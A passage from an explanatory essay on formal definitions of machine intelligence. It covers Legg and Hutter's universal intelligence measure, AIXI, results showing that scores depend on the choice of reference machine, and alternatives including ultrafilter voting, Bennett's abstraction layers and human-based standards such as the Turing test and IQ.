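also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four numbers, and it gives 58 for the fifth. It is 2k with an extra part, 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), which is zero for each of the first four. If we replace the 2 in front of the brackets with another number, we can make the fifth number anything we like. The evidence alone therefore doesn't favour 10 at all. People choose it because the rule behind it is simpler, and the testers mark it as correct.

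An agent that follows Occam's razor will sometimes do worse than one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note. After a few rounds an intelligent player says yes every time, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew, so the measure has to reward good guesses on average, over many environments, rather than success in any one of them.

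*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Intelligence tests are weak evidence for a definition that should not depend on humans, since they show only what human testers consider correct. A better argument starts from the requirement that the weights of infinitely many environments add up to a finite total. Only a finite number of environments can then have a weight above any given level. Only a finite number have programs shorter than any given length, so any workable weighting must give a very small weight to every environment beyond some length, and these include the very complex ones. But this argument doesn't determine how fast the weights should fall, or which of the simple environments should get the most weight.

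Legg and Hutter give each environment μ the weight 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, since a bit has two possible values.

### Complex and difficult environments

A complex environment can be easy. For example, a game might have thousands of characters, changing weather and a stock market, but always give the player the highest possible reward whatever she does. The program for this game is very long and she will rarely predict what happens next, but she can't do badly. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to explanations of what is happening in an environment. An explanation of this game has to cover the weather and the stock market, even though neither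 affects the reward.

Legg and Hutter's account of difficulty leaves out running time. A program that plays perfect Go by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game is quite short, although no computer could finish running it. If program length measures the complexity of a solution, Go is not a difficult game, and most players would dispute that. For practical tests, they suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with measures that also count running time.

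### The formula

Universal intelligence is the sum of an agent's values in all these environments, each multiplied by its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1. No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Every agent's score therefore lies between 0 and 1.

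To see what the weights do, suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 8 bits. A specialist does perfectly in the most complex one and badly in the others, while a generalist does well in the two simpler ones.

| | 3-bit environment | 5-bit environment | 8-bit environment | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/256 | |
| Specialist's reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.020 |
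| Generalist's reward | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.119 |

The specialist's score is 0.1/8 + 0.1/32 + 1.0/256, or about 0.020. The generalist's is 0.8/8 + 0.6/32 + 0.1/256, or about 0.119, which is about six times as high. If all three environments counted equally, the specialist would average 0.4 and the generalist 0.5. The specialist's perfect result in the 8-bit environment adds less than 0.004 to its score. Raising its reward in the 3-bit environment from 0.1 to about 0.13 would add as much.

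Real environments are far more complex than this. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long can add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to an agent's score, less than one part in 10³⁰. Skill at any single complex task therefore makes almost no difference to Υ. Legg and Hutter intended this, since they wanted to measure generality. But it also means most of an agent's score comes from environments much simpler than anything a person deals with in daily life.

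### Ranking simple agents

Legg and Hutter applied the formula to several agents that they could describe exactly. The weakest, apart from agents that try to do badly, chooses its actions at random. It still receives some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even the simplest regularity.

The next agent, the basic learner, keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record for its current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter place it above the random agent because many environments have some structure it can use. They also place it above Deep Blue, which plays chess extremely well but fails to exploit trivial regularities elsewhere. They don't say whether Deep Blue scores higher or lower than the random agent.

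The basic learner can't connect its present action with its previous one. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can go up or down, sees nothing, and gets a reward only when its action differs from the last. The best policy is to alternate, but the learner's table records only how much reward "up" and "down" have each brought overall. An agent whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards will learn to alternate.

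Their next example requires planning. A child in a playground can rest at the bottom of a slide or climb it. In round k, resting gives a reward of 2^−k/16, climbing gives nothing, and sliding down, which happens in the round after a climb, gives 2^−k. A child who always rests gets 1/16 in total, while one who climbs every time gets 1/3, more than five times as much. An agent that looks only at the next reward will stay at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance. The two-step planner chooses the action with the highest estimated total reward over the next two rounds, so it climbs, and Legg and Hutter rank it above the agent that has the same memory but doesn't plan.

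Legg and Hutter argue for this ranking without fully proving it. They hold that the basic learner does better than the random agent in almost all environments, but their own game that rewards alternating between up and down looks like an exception. The random agent changes direction half the time. Once a change has brought a reward, the basic learner attributes the reward to the action it changed to and mostly repeats that action, so it gets less reward than the random agent. An agent with a longer memory can also do worse at first, because its bigger table takes longer to fill. This matters in an environment with a limited total reward, which may give out most of it early. The ranking can still hold if gains in other environments outweigh these losses, which seems likely. Legg and Hutter say it is usually difficult to establish which of two more sophisticated agents has the higher score.

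### AIXI

No agent can score higher than AIXI, which Hutter had already introduced in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as one it might be in, and begins by giving each environment μ the weight 2^−K(μ). After every observation and reward, it lowers the weights of the environments that made this outcome unlikely and rules out those that made it impossible. It then works out the possible futures under each remaining environment and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

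A miniature version has only two possible worlds and two buttons. In the first world, whose program has 3 bits, pressing the red button earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. In the second world, whose program has 5 bits, the blue button earns these rewards instead. In each world, the other button earns nothing.

| Policy | Reward in the 3-bit world | Reward in the 5-bit world | Weighted total |
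|---|---|---|---|
| Always press blue | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Press blue, and switch if it doesn't pay | 0.5 | 1 | 0.094 |
| Always press red | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Press red, and switch if it doesn't pay | 1 | 0.5 | 0.141 |

AIXI would follow the last policy. It presses red first because the world in which red is rewarded has four times the weight, and it switches to blue after one failure. In the 5-bit world it does worse than an agent that always presses blue. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward across all environments with these weights.

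AIXI has the highest universal intelligence, Υ, because it maximises the sum that defines Υ. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match the equations for AIXI, so AIXI's top rank is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence. Theorems about AIXI's performance in particular environments are better evidence. Legg and Hutter report a proof that AIXI converges to the best possible performance wherever a general agent can, including in many problems of prediction, classification and repeated choice. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally in every computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that this fails for some choices of the initial weights, and that more exploration can help.

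Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which no program can compute. Even with those values, its planning would take far too long. Υ also depends on these complexities, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a real agent.

### The human score

Legg and Hutter don't say how high a human would score. They expect that a person would find and use the pattern in extremely simple environments. They are unsure about more complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They suggest that people might not score very high compared to some machine learning algorithms, and that only experiments could settle the question.

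They also speculate that if someone proved that no feasible machine could score above a certain level, and humans did score above it, this would show that something in the human mind is incomputable. They know of no such limit. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't provide one, because it assumes that all environments have equal weight.

Υ leaves open how well humans would score, whereas a definition that used human beings as its exemplar would make them intelligent by definition. A fairly plain learning program could conceivably outscore its programmer under Υ. Some readers may conclude from this that the formula measures something other than intelligence. Legg and Hutter would reply that a high-scoring machine is powerful and flexible whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

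### What the measure depends on

Legg and Hutter call their measure, Υ, "in no way anthropocentric", since it refers to computation rather than to any species or culture. They say it places no limits on what an agent is made of or how it works inside, and that an agent's score, unlike an IQ, doesn't depend on how other agents perform. They also claim that Υ depends on no subjective criteria, though they concede that changing the reference machine can change how agents compare.

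Before applying the formula, someone has to specify what the agent is and what its inputs, outputs and rewards are. To measure a rat's intelligence, for example, they would have to decide how to present the observations. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses. A rat may therefore act differently when it receives its observations as smells than when it receives them as flashes of light. These are different policies and can have different scores, as GPT-6 Astra did with its two harnesses.

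The reward raises a similar difficulty. An experimenter can give the rat food, but a rat that has just eaten may ignore the food and score badly even though it is just as able. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that when an agent has only rewards to guide it, it is hard to separate solving a task from finding out what the task is.

Any policy counts as an agent, so even a stone resting on a button is one. Its Υ is positive because some environments reward pressing that button in every round. The stone scores near the bottom of the scale, but the formula sets no minimum score for being an agent.

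Later work suggests that the separate reward channel, at least, is not essential. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a form of AIXI that maximises a utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history, so environments need only produce observations. A best policy is guaranteed to exist only if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. If pressing a button in round n is worth 1 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth nothing, for example, there is no best policy, because pressing it one round later is always better but never pressing it is worst. This approach replaces the assumption about rewards with the assumption that somebody supplies the utility function.

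### The measure since 2024

Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Their textbook also covers practical approximations, including one that replaces the sum over all environments with an efficient prediction method called context tree weighting, and plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining every one. The notes for an episode of the podcast Cartesian Cafe (2024) on the same theory say that "artificial superintelligence" would describe AIXI better than "artificial general intelligence".

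Researchers who want to compute a score usually have to change the formula. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which concerns the energy that intelligence requires, starts with Υ, then replaces it with a finite list of tasks, each weighted for difficulty. This can be computed, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, which Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid.

Genewein and colleagues present universal intelligence as a continuous scale that extends from present systems past human level, with AIXI at the far end. They say their use of it is "not literal" but is meant to show what happens as people judge intelligence by larger and larger classes of tasks. They also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model, because AIXI starts with no experience and learns throughout its lifetime. A fair comparison would be between AIXI and the model's design and training method together,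 or between the trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

They also acknowledge a gap in the theory. AIXI models only computable environments, but is itself incomputable. It therefore can't model a world that contains AIXI, so it can't model itself as part of its surroundings or recognise another agent of its own kind. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory to embedded agents addresses both problems.

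Genewein and colleagues use human performance to mark levels on the scale. They describe artificial general intelligence as roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as a level above large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. These marks don't make the scale itself depend on humans, just as marking the freezing point of water on a thermometer doesn't make the thermometer depend on water. But for readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they also consider counting only tasks of present or future human interest, or giving those tasks more weight. Strictly limiting the tasks in this way would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI. It would also make the score depend on humans, though the definition still wouldn't require an agent to have any particular features.

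## Does their measure depend on an arbitrary choice of computer?

Universal intelligence weights environments by program length, which depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter thought the choice of machine mattered little because of the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Here c is the length of the longer of the two translators, the programs that let each machine imitate the other.

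For compression, c hardly matters. If the shortest program for a film is eight billion bits long and the translator takes 10,000 bits, switching computers changes the length by at most about a millionth. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls the measure universal because any universal computer gives roughly the same values.

Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the constant does little harm in prediction either. Ray Solomonoff's prediction method from the 1960s also gives shorter programs more weight. If a program can generate a sequence, the number of mistakes the method makes on it is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. A badly chosen machine therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever.

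### Why the constant matters for agents

An environment's weight is 2^−K(μ), so adding 10 bits to its shortest program divides its weight by 1,024. Most of an agent's score comes from environments with short programs, and c may exceed the length of those programs.

The choice of machine can affect how the specialist and the generalist rank. On the first machine, the generalist scored 0.119 and the specialist scored 0.020. Suppose another universal machine runs the same three environments with programs of 6, 7 and 1 bits.

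| | First environment | Second environment | Third environment | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program on the old machine | 3 bits | 5 bits | 8 bits | |
| Program on the new machine | 6 bits | 7 bits | 1 bit | |
| New weight | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/2 | |
| Specialist's reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.502 |
| Generalist's reward | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.067 |

The specialist's score is now 0.1/64 + 0.1/128 + 1.0/2, or about 0.502, and the generalist's is 0.8/64 + 0.6/128 + 0.1/2, or about 0.067. The generalist used to score about six times as much as the specialist, and now the specialist scores more than seven times as much as the generalist. Neither agent's behavior has changed, and no program's length has changed by more than 7 bits.

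The invariance theorem preserves the ranking of two agents if one is far enough ahead. If switching computers changes no program's length by more than c bits, it changes no score by more than a factor of 2^c, so the ranking can't reverse if one agent scores more than 2^(2c) times as much as the other. Even when c is only 10, that is about a million times as much. Leike and Hutter mention that it is natural to choose the weights so that a random agent scores 1/2. Since no score can exceed 1, no agent could then score more than twice as much as the random one, and the theorem would not guarantee that AIXI stays ahead of it when the computer changes.

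### A measure that tests only chess

The weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, so a machine that gives more weight to one environment has less left for the others. Bédard's notes prove this limit, called Kraft's inequality, by assigning each program the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. A program of k bits gets an interval of length 2^−k. No program is the beginning of another, so the intervals don't overlap and their lengths add up to at most 1.

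Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that a machine can spend nearly all of this weight on any single environment. His machine follows three rules:

- If the program is "1", it runs the chosen environment.
- If the program begins with between one and n zeros and then a 1, it never stops.
- If the program begins with n + 1 zeros, it passes the rest to an ordinary universal machine.

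The machine is still universal, since it can run any ordinary program after n + 1 zeros. But the chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others have a combined weight of less than 2^−n. An agent's score is therefore half its reward in the chosen environment, plus an amount less than 2^−n.

Suppose the chosen environment is chess and n is 10. If Deep Blue earns 0.9 at chess, it scores at least 0.45 overall. An agent that earns 0.05 at chess and does perfectly everywhere else scores less than 0.026 overall. With this choice of computer, Legg and Hutter's formula measures skill at chess.

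Hibbard also described an environment designed to give AIXI in particular a low reward. It contains a finite table of AIXI's actions in the first n rounds, gives no reward for those actions, and gives another agent the full reward. If most of the reward comes in those rounds and the measure's reference machine gives this environment enough weight, the other agent can outscore AIXI. This is consistent with AIXI's top rank, which holds only when AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

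### How to make AIXI fail

Leike and Hutter, one of whom had helped invent the measure, went further. They discount later rewards explicitly and allow a slightly larger class of environments. For an AIXI that counts only the rewards from its first m rounds, they constructed a universal machine on which every policy is equally good (Theorem 6).

Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons, red or blue, in each round. The new machine reads the first m bits of a program as a list of swaps, one bit per round, and runs the rest of the program as usual. If a round's bit is 1, the machine swaps the two buttons in that round. Each ordinary program therefore has 2^m versions of equal length, one for every pattern of swaps. If m is 1, a world that rewards pressing red has an equally likely counterpart that rewards pressing blue. If m is 3, there are eight versions, and whichever three buttons the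 agent presses, the original program receives each possible sequence of three presses in exactly one version. The agent's choices don't affect its expected reward, so all policies tie for the highest score.

This construction counts every program for an environment and not just the shortest, which is another standard way to set the weights. Hibbard had already remarked that summing over programs could give all agents nearly the same score. Leike and Hutter call their machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The theorem also fails for that machine if AIXI lives longer than m rounds.

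Theorem 7 doesn't need a limited lifetime. It makes AIXI follow any computable policy π, however foolish, for as long as AIXI expects more than some small amount ε from it. Let ξ be an ordinary weighted mixture of all the environments. Leike and Hutter add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They call this fate "hell". The new mixture is

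ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

If ε is 0.01, AIXI starts out about 99% confident that it is in ν, where disobedience leads to hell. If it disobeys, its expected reward is at most 0.0099, even if the ordinary mixture ξ would have given it the highest possible reward. So if following π has an expected reward of 0.3, AIXI will follow π. It never finds out that disobedience doesn't lead to hell, because ν and ξ produce the same observations as long as it obeys. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior.

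Changing machines harms an agent much more than a predictor. A predictor sees the next item whether or not it guessed correctly, so it can correct its beliefs after a mistake, but an agent sees only what follows from the actions it takes. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, a dogmatic AIXI would keep following a policy that guesses one bit in three correctly, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. An AIXI that cared only about the next reward would do well at the same task, because a threat of later punishment wouldn't deter it.

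Three corollaries apply the dogmatic prior, or a similar trick, to the measure. In Corollary 13, the measure stays fixed and AIXI's machine changes. Some computable policy scores close to the minimum, because it can copy the worst agent's early actions from a long enough table. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy imitates it for as long as the rewards matter, so it also scores close to the minimum.

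Corollary 14 keeps AIXI fixed and changes the machine used in the measure. If AIXI's first action is to press red, the new machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment where pressing red first means never getting any reward, and any other first action brings full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most ε, while an agent that starts with blue scores at least 1 − ε. With ε at 0.001, no agent that picks its first action without randomness scores between 0.001 and 0.999, although Genewein and colleagues present universal intelligence as a continuous scale.

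According to Corollary 15, any computable policy scores within ε of the maximum on some machine. To prove it, Leike and Hutter choose a machine whose AIXI is dogmatic about that policy. This AIXI has the highest score on its own machine, and the policy scores nearly the same because AIXI follows it. They point out that the policy could be to do nothing, so the stone resting on a button also scores close to the maximum on some machine.

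### Equal weights and no weights

Giving all environments the same weight isn't a general way to avoid this choice. It is impossible with infinitely many environments, and with a finite list it can give every agent the same score. Suppose a game lasts two rounds, and in each the player presses a red or a blue button. Each press pays 1 or 0, and whether the second press pays can depend on which button the player pressed first. Six payments define a game, two for the first round and two for the second round after each possible first press, so there are 64 possible games.

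A player who starts with red gets paid in 32 of the 64 games. In the second round of those 32 games, red pays in 16 and blue pays in 16, so being paid for red doesn't help her choose what to press next. Her average total is 1 whatever rule she follows.

This is a small case of a No Free Lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version, that all methods of optimisation perform equally well on average over all finite environments. Hibbard proved a version for agents in environments that have a finite number of states and never return to an earlier one. For every environment that gives one reward for an action in a certain state, there is another that differs only in giving a different reward there. The agent can't tell the two apart until it has acted, and it never returns to that state to use what it learned. If environments of the same size have equal weight,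 every agent therefore receives the average of the possible rewards.

Hibbard appeals to the second law of thermodynamics to defend the condition that no state repeats, which may look artificial. He concludes that a useful measure must give more weight to environments where the past is a guide to the future. But that leaves open how much more weight they should get and which regularities should count.

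We can also compare agents without weights. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved in their Theorem 18 that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seemed to support treating it as an ideal, but in this class that property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

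To prove this, they give each policy "buddy environments" that favour it. For example, a clever planner can't dominate the policy of always pressing red. The planner must press blue at some point, or the two would always act alike. The red policy's buddy environment produces the observations and rewards that lead up to that point, then gives full reward forever for red and nothing for blue. The planner does worse there than the red policy. The same argument works for any two policies that act differently, so the comparison can't rank one above the other.

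*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* helps explain why this matters. Decision theorists usually start by discarding dominated options, a step on which the paper reports near-consensus. They then choose among the rest, for which the paper says there are at most "reasonable" ways to proceed. Theorem 18 means that the first step eliminates no policies here, so the choice depends entirely on the second step, on which theorists disagree.

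Another standard is whether an agent learns to do as well as anyone could in its situation. Leike and Hutter discuss Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds extra exploration to AIXI. In every computable environment, the gap between the reward BayesExp can expect and the reward an ideal agent could expect from the same position shrinks toward zero on average, whatever the machine. But an agent can also close that gap by falling into a trap. A robot at the bottom of a pit, where nothing it does earns a reward, is doing as well as anyone could from there. BayesExp also has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. So this standard doesn't seem to measure intelligence, even though it doesn't depend on the choice of machine.

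### Is there a natural choice?

Any ranking by total reward therefore needs unequal weights, and Legg and Hutter rely on Occam's razor to choose them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective* objects that "simplicity" is vague and that people differ enormously in how they interpret it. It quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who used simplicity to choose between theories but granted that it defies "completely objective specification". It also finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, since simple things such as elementary particles exist alongside complex things such as the galaxies they form.

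Legg and Hutter can answer the charge of vagueness with Kolmogorov complexity, which is exact once someone has chosen a machine. But people who disagree about what is simple can then disagree about which machine to choose. Hibbard adds that short programs have a different role here than in prediction. A predictor looks for programs that could explain what it has seen, whereas the measure uses programs as environments to test an agent. Longer programs are often harder tests, so perhaps they should count for more. He acknowledges that with infinitely many environments, the weights have to approach zero as complexity grows.

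Most people would reject the machines in these proofs as contrived, and the theorems don't show that switching between sensible machines changes which agents count as intelligent. In a practical test by Legg and Joel Veness, the ranking of agents held when the machine was changed slightly. But a definition that relies on sensible machines still needs a criterion for which machines are sensible.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) attributes to Legg and Hutter the suggestion to use the universal machine with the fewest states. This would exclude a machine with a long built-in table of favoured environments. But the number of states isn't a neutral measure of simplicity either, because a machine usually needs fewer states if it can write more kinds of symbol. Somebody would first have to fix the number of symbols and tapes, then choose among any machines that tied.

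Hibbard preferred an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic. He would set a minimum program length so that a few tiny environments couldn't dominate the score, and a maximum so that the number of environments was finite. He wanted the environments to resemble the physical world, which people describe largely with numbers. In his view, a definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions that people develop by using their minds in that world. This is a reasonable basis for a test, but it gives up the claim that the measure doesn't depend on human intuition.

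Another suggestion is to admit only machines that have short translators to and from a trusted one. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on how long the translators have to be for their own machines.

| | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that makes all policies equal for m rounds | Enough to describe the ordinary machine and m, plus a constant | m |
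| Machine that makes AIXI dogmatic about π | Enough to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε, plus a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

If AIXI's lifetime is 1,000 rounds, the machine that makes all policies equal needs up to 1,000 extra bits in one direction, so a strict limit might exclude it. The dogmatic machine is much harder to exclude. With ε at 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. In the other direction, a simple policy such as "always press red" adds very little to the description. A limit strict enough to exclude this machine would probably exclude many ordinary machines too. Leike and Hutter themselves object that the rule only moves the choice to the trusted machine.

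### Müller's search for a natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tries to find a natural universal computer without assuming in advance that any particular one is natural. Let s be a record of a million coin tosses. If an ordinary universal computer gets random bits as its input, the probability that it prints s is about 2^−1,000,000, because s almost certainly has no short program. Müller then defines a second computer that prints s when its input is 0 and, when the input begins with 1, passes the rest to the ordinary computer. The second computer is also universal, but the probability that it prints s is more than one half.

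Most people would call the second computer unnatural, and Müller looked for a mathematical reason. The second computer needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million to imitate the second. Perhaps unnatural computers are those that are hard for others to imitate. To make this exact, he considered a random walk through the universal computers. A computer that has read one bit treats the rest of its input as some other computer would, so each random bit is a step from one computer to another. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each computer in the long run, those shares would measure how natural each one is. Averaging complexity across the computers, weighted by those shares, would give a measure that favoured no particular machine.

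Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed an endless series of universal computers, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters this series may never come back. He compares the series to a computer virus, because each computer in it imitates many slightly altered copies of itself.

The walk does settle down within some smaller sets of computers, but Müller found no natural way to pick one set. If we take a suitable set and rename all the outputs by some computable rule, we get another set that is just as suitable. In his physical interpretation, strings are names for the objects they describe, and nothing in the objects determines which should have the short names. He argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will meet this problem. We can't avoid it by favoring simpler renaming rules, because we would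 need a reference machine to measure how simple they are.

### Letting the environments vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) drops the weights and treats the environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie. An agent gains as much from winning by 0.00001 as by 10,000. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 gives an equivalent environment.

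It is difficult to turn infinitely many votes into a result. Kenneth Arrow proved that when the number of voters is finite, only a dictatorship satisfies two modest conditions: the group prefers one candidate to another whenever every voter does, and its preference between two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two. A dictatorship here would mean that one environment decides every comparison between agents, much as chess does on Hibbard's machine. Alexander shows why that is a bad measure. For any agent, a second agent that ignores everything it observes and repeats the first agent's actions in that environment earns the same reward.

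With infinitely many voters, other solutions exist, and each one corresponds to a free ultrafilter. This is a rule that says which sets of environments are winning blocs:

- The empty set never wins.
- If a set wins, every larger set that contains it also wins.
- If two sets win, the environments they have in common also win.
- For any set of environments, either that set wins or all the remaining environments do.
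- No single environment wins by itself.

A rule like this ranks any two deterministic agents and never produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

But there are many free ultrafilters, and they can disagree. Suppose we number the environments so that the even ones reward pressing red and the odd ones reward pressing blue. An agent that always presses red wins in every even environment, and one that always presses blue wins in every odd one. One of these two sets of environments has to be a winning bloc, but nothing in the agents or the environments determines which. Somebody has to choose the ultrafilter, and although free ultrafilters exist, mathematicians have proved that nobody can exhibit a concrete example of one.

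Alexander accepts this. He thinks that a definition that can't avoid arbitrary choices should leave them as an open parameter, and that different electorates may measure different types of intelligence. His approach also yields some results that hold for every electorate. For example, a team can act as A if the first observation is an even number and as B if it is odd. If A beats A′ and B beats B′, this team always beats the corresponding team of A′ and B′. But we can only use this result to derive some comparisons from others, not to establish whether A beats A′ in the first place.

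### Software and the machine that runs it

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that Leike and Hutter's results point to a mistake in how researchers think about artificial intelligence. Let f₁ be a piece of software, f₂ the hardware that interprets it and f₃ the world in which it succeeds or fails. The outcome is then f₃(f₂(f₁)). The same software can behave differently on different hardware, so a claim about how well f₁ performs by itself has no definite meaning.

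Bennett compares this to the philosophy of René Descartes, who believed that an immaterial mind moves the body through the pineal gland. In Bennett's view, AI researchers have replaced the mind with software and the gland with a Turing machine, and he calls the result "computational dualism". Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, adds that the person who decides whether a system has fulfilled its purpose is also part of that system's environment.

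The argument is a sound warning about programs. GPT-6 Astra, for example, earned different scores when different harnesses ran the same network. But the argument applies less directly to Legg and Hutter's measure, which scores a policy, and a policy already describes what software and hardware do together. The reference machine determines the measure's weights and, in AIXI's case, the agent's initial beliefs, but it isn't the hardware that runs the agent. Two AIXIs with different reference machines are two policies, and each has a definite reward in every environment. How to add up those rewards remains an open question. Bennett himself calls his notation only an informal analogy.

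His alternative starts with the whole environment and describes the agent as part of it. A fact is something true in some of the environment's possible states. Since no real system can represent every fact, Bennett selects a limited vocabulary of them, which he calls an abstraction layer. A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together. A task consists of some input statements and the correct ways of completing them. A policy is a statement that restricts how the system completes the inputs.

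Bennett argues that a learning system should choose the weakest policy that fits its examples, meaning the one that leaves open the most completions, because this policy has the best chance of also working on new cases. He presents weakness as a property of what a policy does, and simplicity as a property of how someone writes it down.

This removes the reference machine, but which rule counts as weaker can still depend on the vocabulary. Suppose a system has to choose between the rules "it is red" and "it is round". If the vocabulary contains "red", "round" and "square", three statements include "red": "red" alone, "red and round", and "red and square". Only two include "round", because nothing is both round and square, so "red" is the weaker rule. If the vocabulary instead contains "red", "round" and "blue", and nothing is both red and blue, the counts are reversed and "round" is weaker.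 The system would then choose differently, even though the objects and the rules are the same.

Bennett also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, since otherwise the environment would "prefer" some goals. But the vocabulary determines which tasks there are, so "equally likely" means something different in each vocabulary. His 2025 paper offers a comparison that needs no probabilities, in which A is more adaptable than B if A completes every task that B completes and more. This ranks a calculator that adds and multiplies above one that only adds. But it can't rank two agents that each succeed at something the other can't do, and if the tasks include buddy environments, that is true of any two agents that act differently.

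Bennett could answer that the ideal vocabulary is the complete one, which contains every fact about every state. He proves that this vocabulary allows the most intelligent behaviour in his sense, though he accepts that no finite system could use it. Nobody would then have to choose the vocabulary if the world has a single correct list of possible states. Physicists would have to determine whether there is such a list, and Bennett doesn't specify in his definition what it contains.

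## Should human beings be the standard instead?

Universal intelligence and its rivals all require somebody to choose a reference machine, an ultrafilter or a vocabulary. If somebody has to choose a standard anyway, they could openly choose human beings.

There is a good case for using human beings as the standard. People can check a human standard, because there are plenty of humans to test and psychologists have been testing them for over a century, but nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. A human standard also fits what people usually want to know. A hospital considering a machine to read scans cares whether it reads them as well as a radiologist, and has little use for the machine's expected reward over all computable environments.

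### The imitation game and IQ

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing began by asking whether machines can think. He thought it absurd to settle what "think" means by surveying how people use the word, so he replaced the question with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the judge often gets it wrong.

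Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and so fail the game. Similarly, a man pretending to be a machine would do badly because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, even though he can think. Turing considered this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. Passing is therefore much stronger evidence than failing, and the game is a poor way to rank machines that fail it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) also criticizes the game for leaving the measurement to human judges, who have no clear definition or procedure of their own.

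IQ tests have a clear procedure, but a score measures only where someone stands in a population. Testers usually set the average at 100 and count each standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, as 15 points. Suppose a group averages 40 correct answers with a standard deviation of 5. A woman with 50 correct answers is two standard deviations above the average, so her IQ is 130. If the group averaged 55 with the same standard deviation, her IQ would be 85. If everyone in a group got ten more answers right, nobody's IQ would change.

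The tests also rely on assumptions that hold for people but not for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. But IBM's Deep Blue played well because its engineers had worked out how to make it do so. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests, but as Chollet points out, its programmer had already found a general solution and written it into the program.

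### Efficient learning

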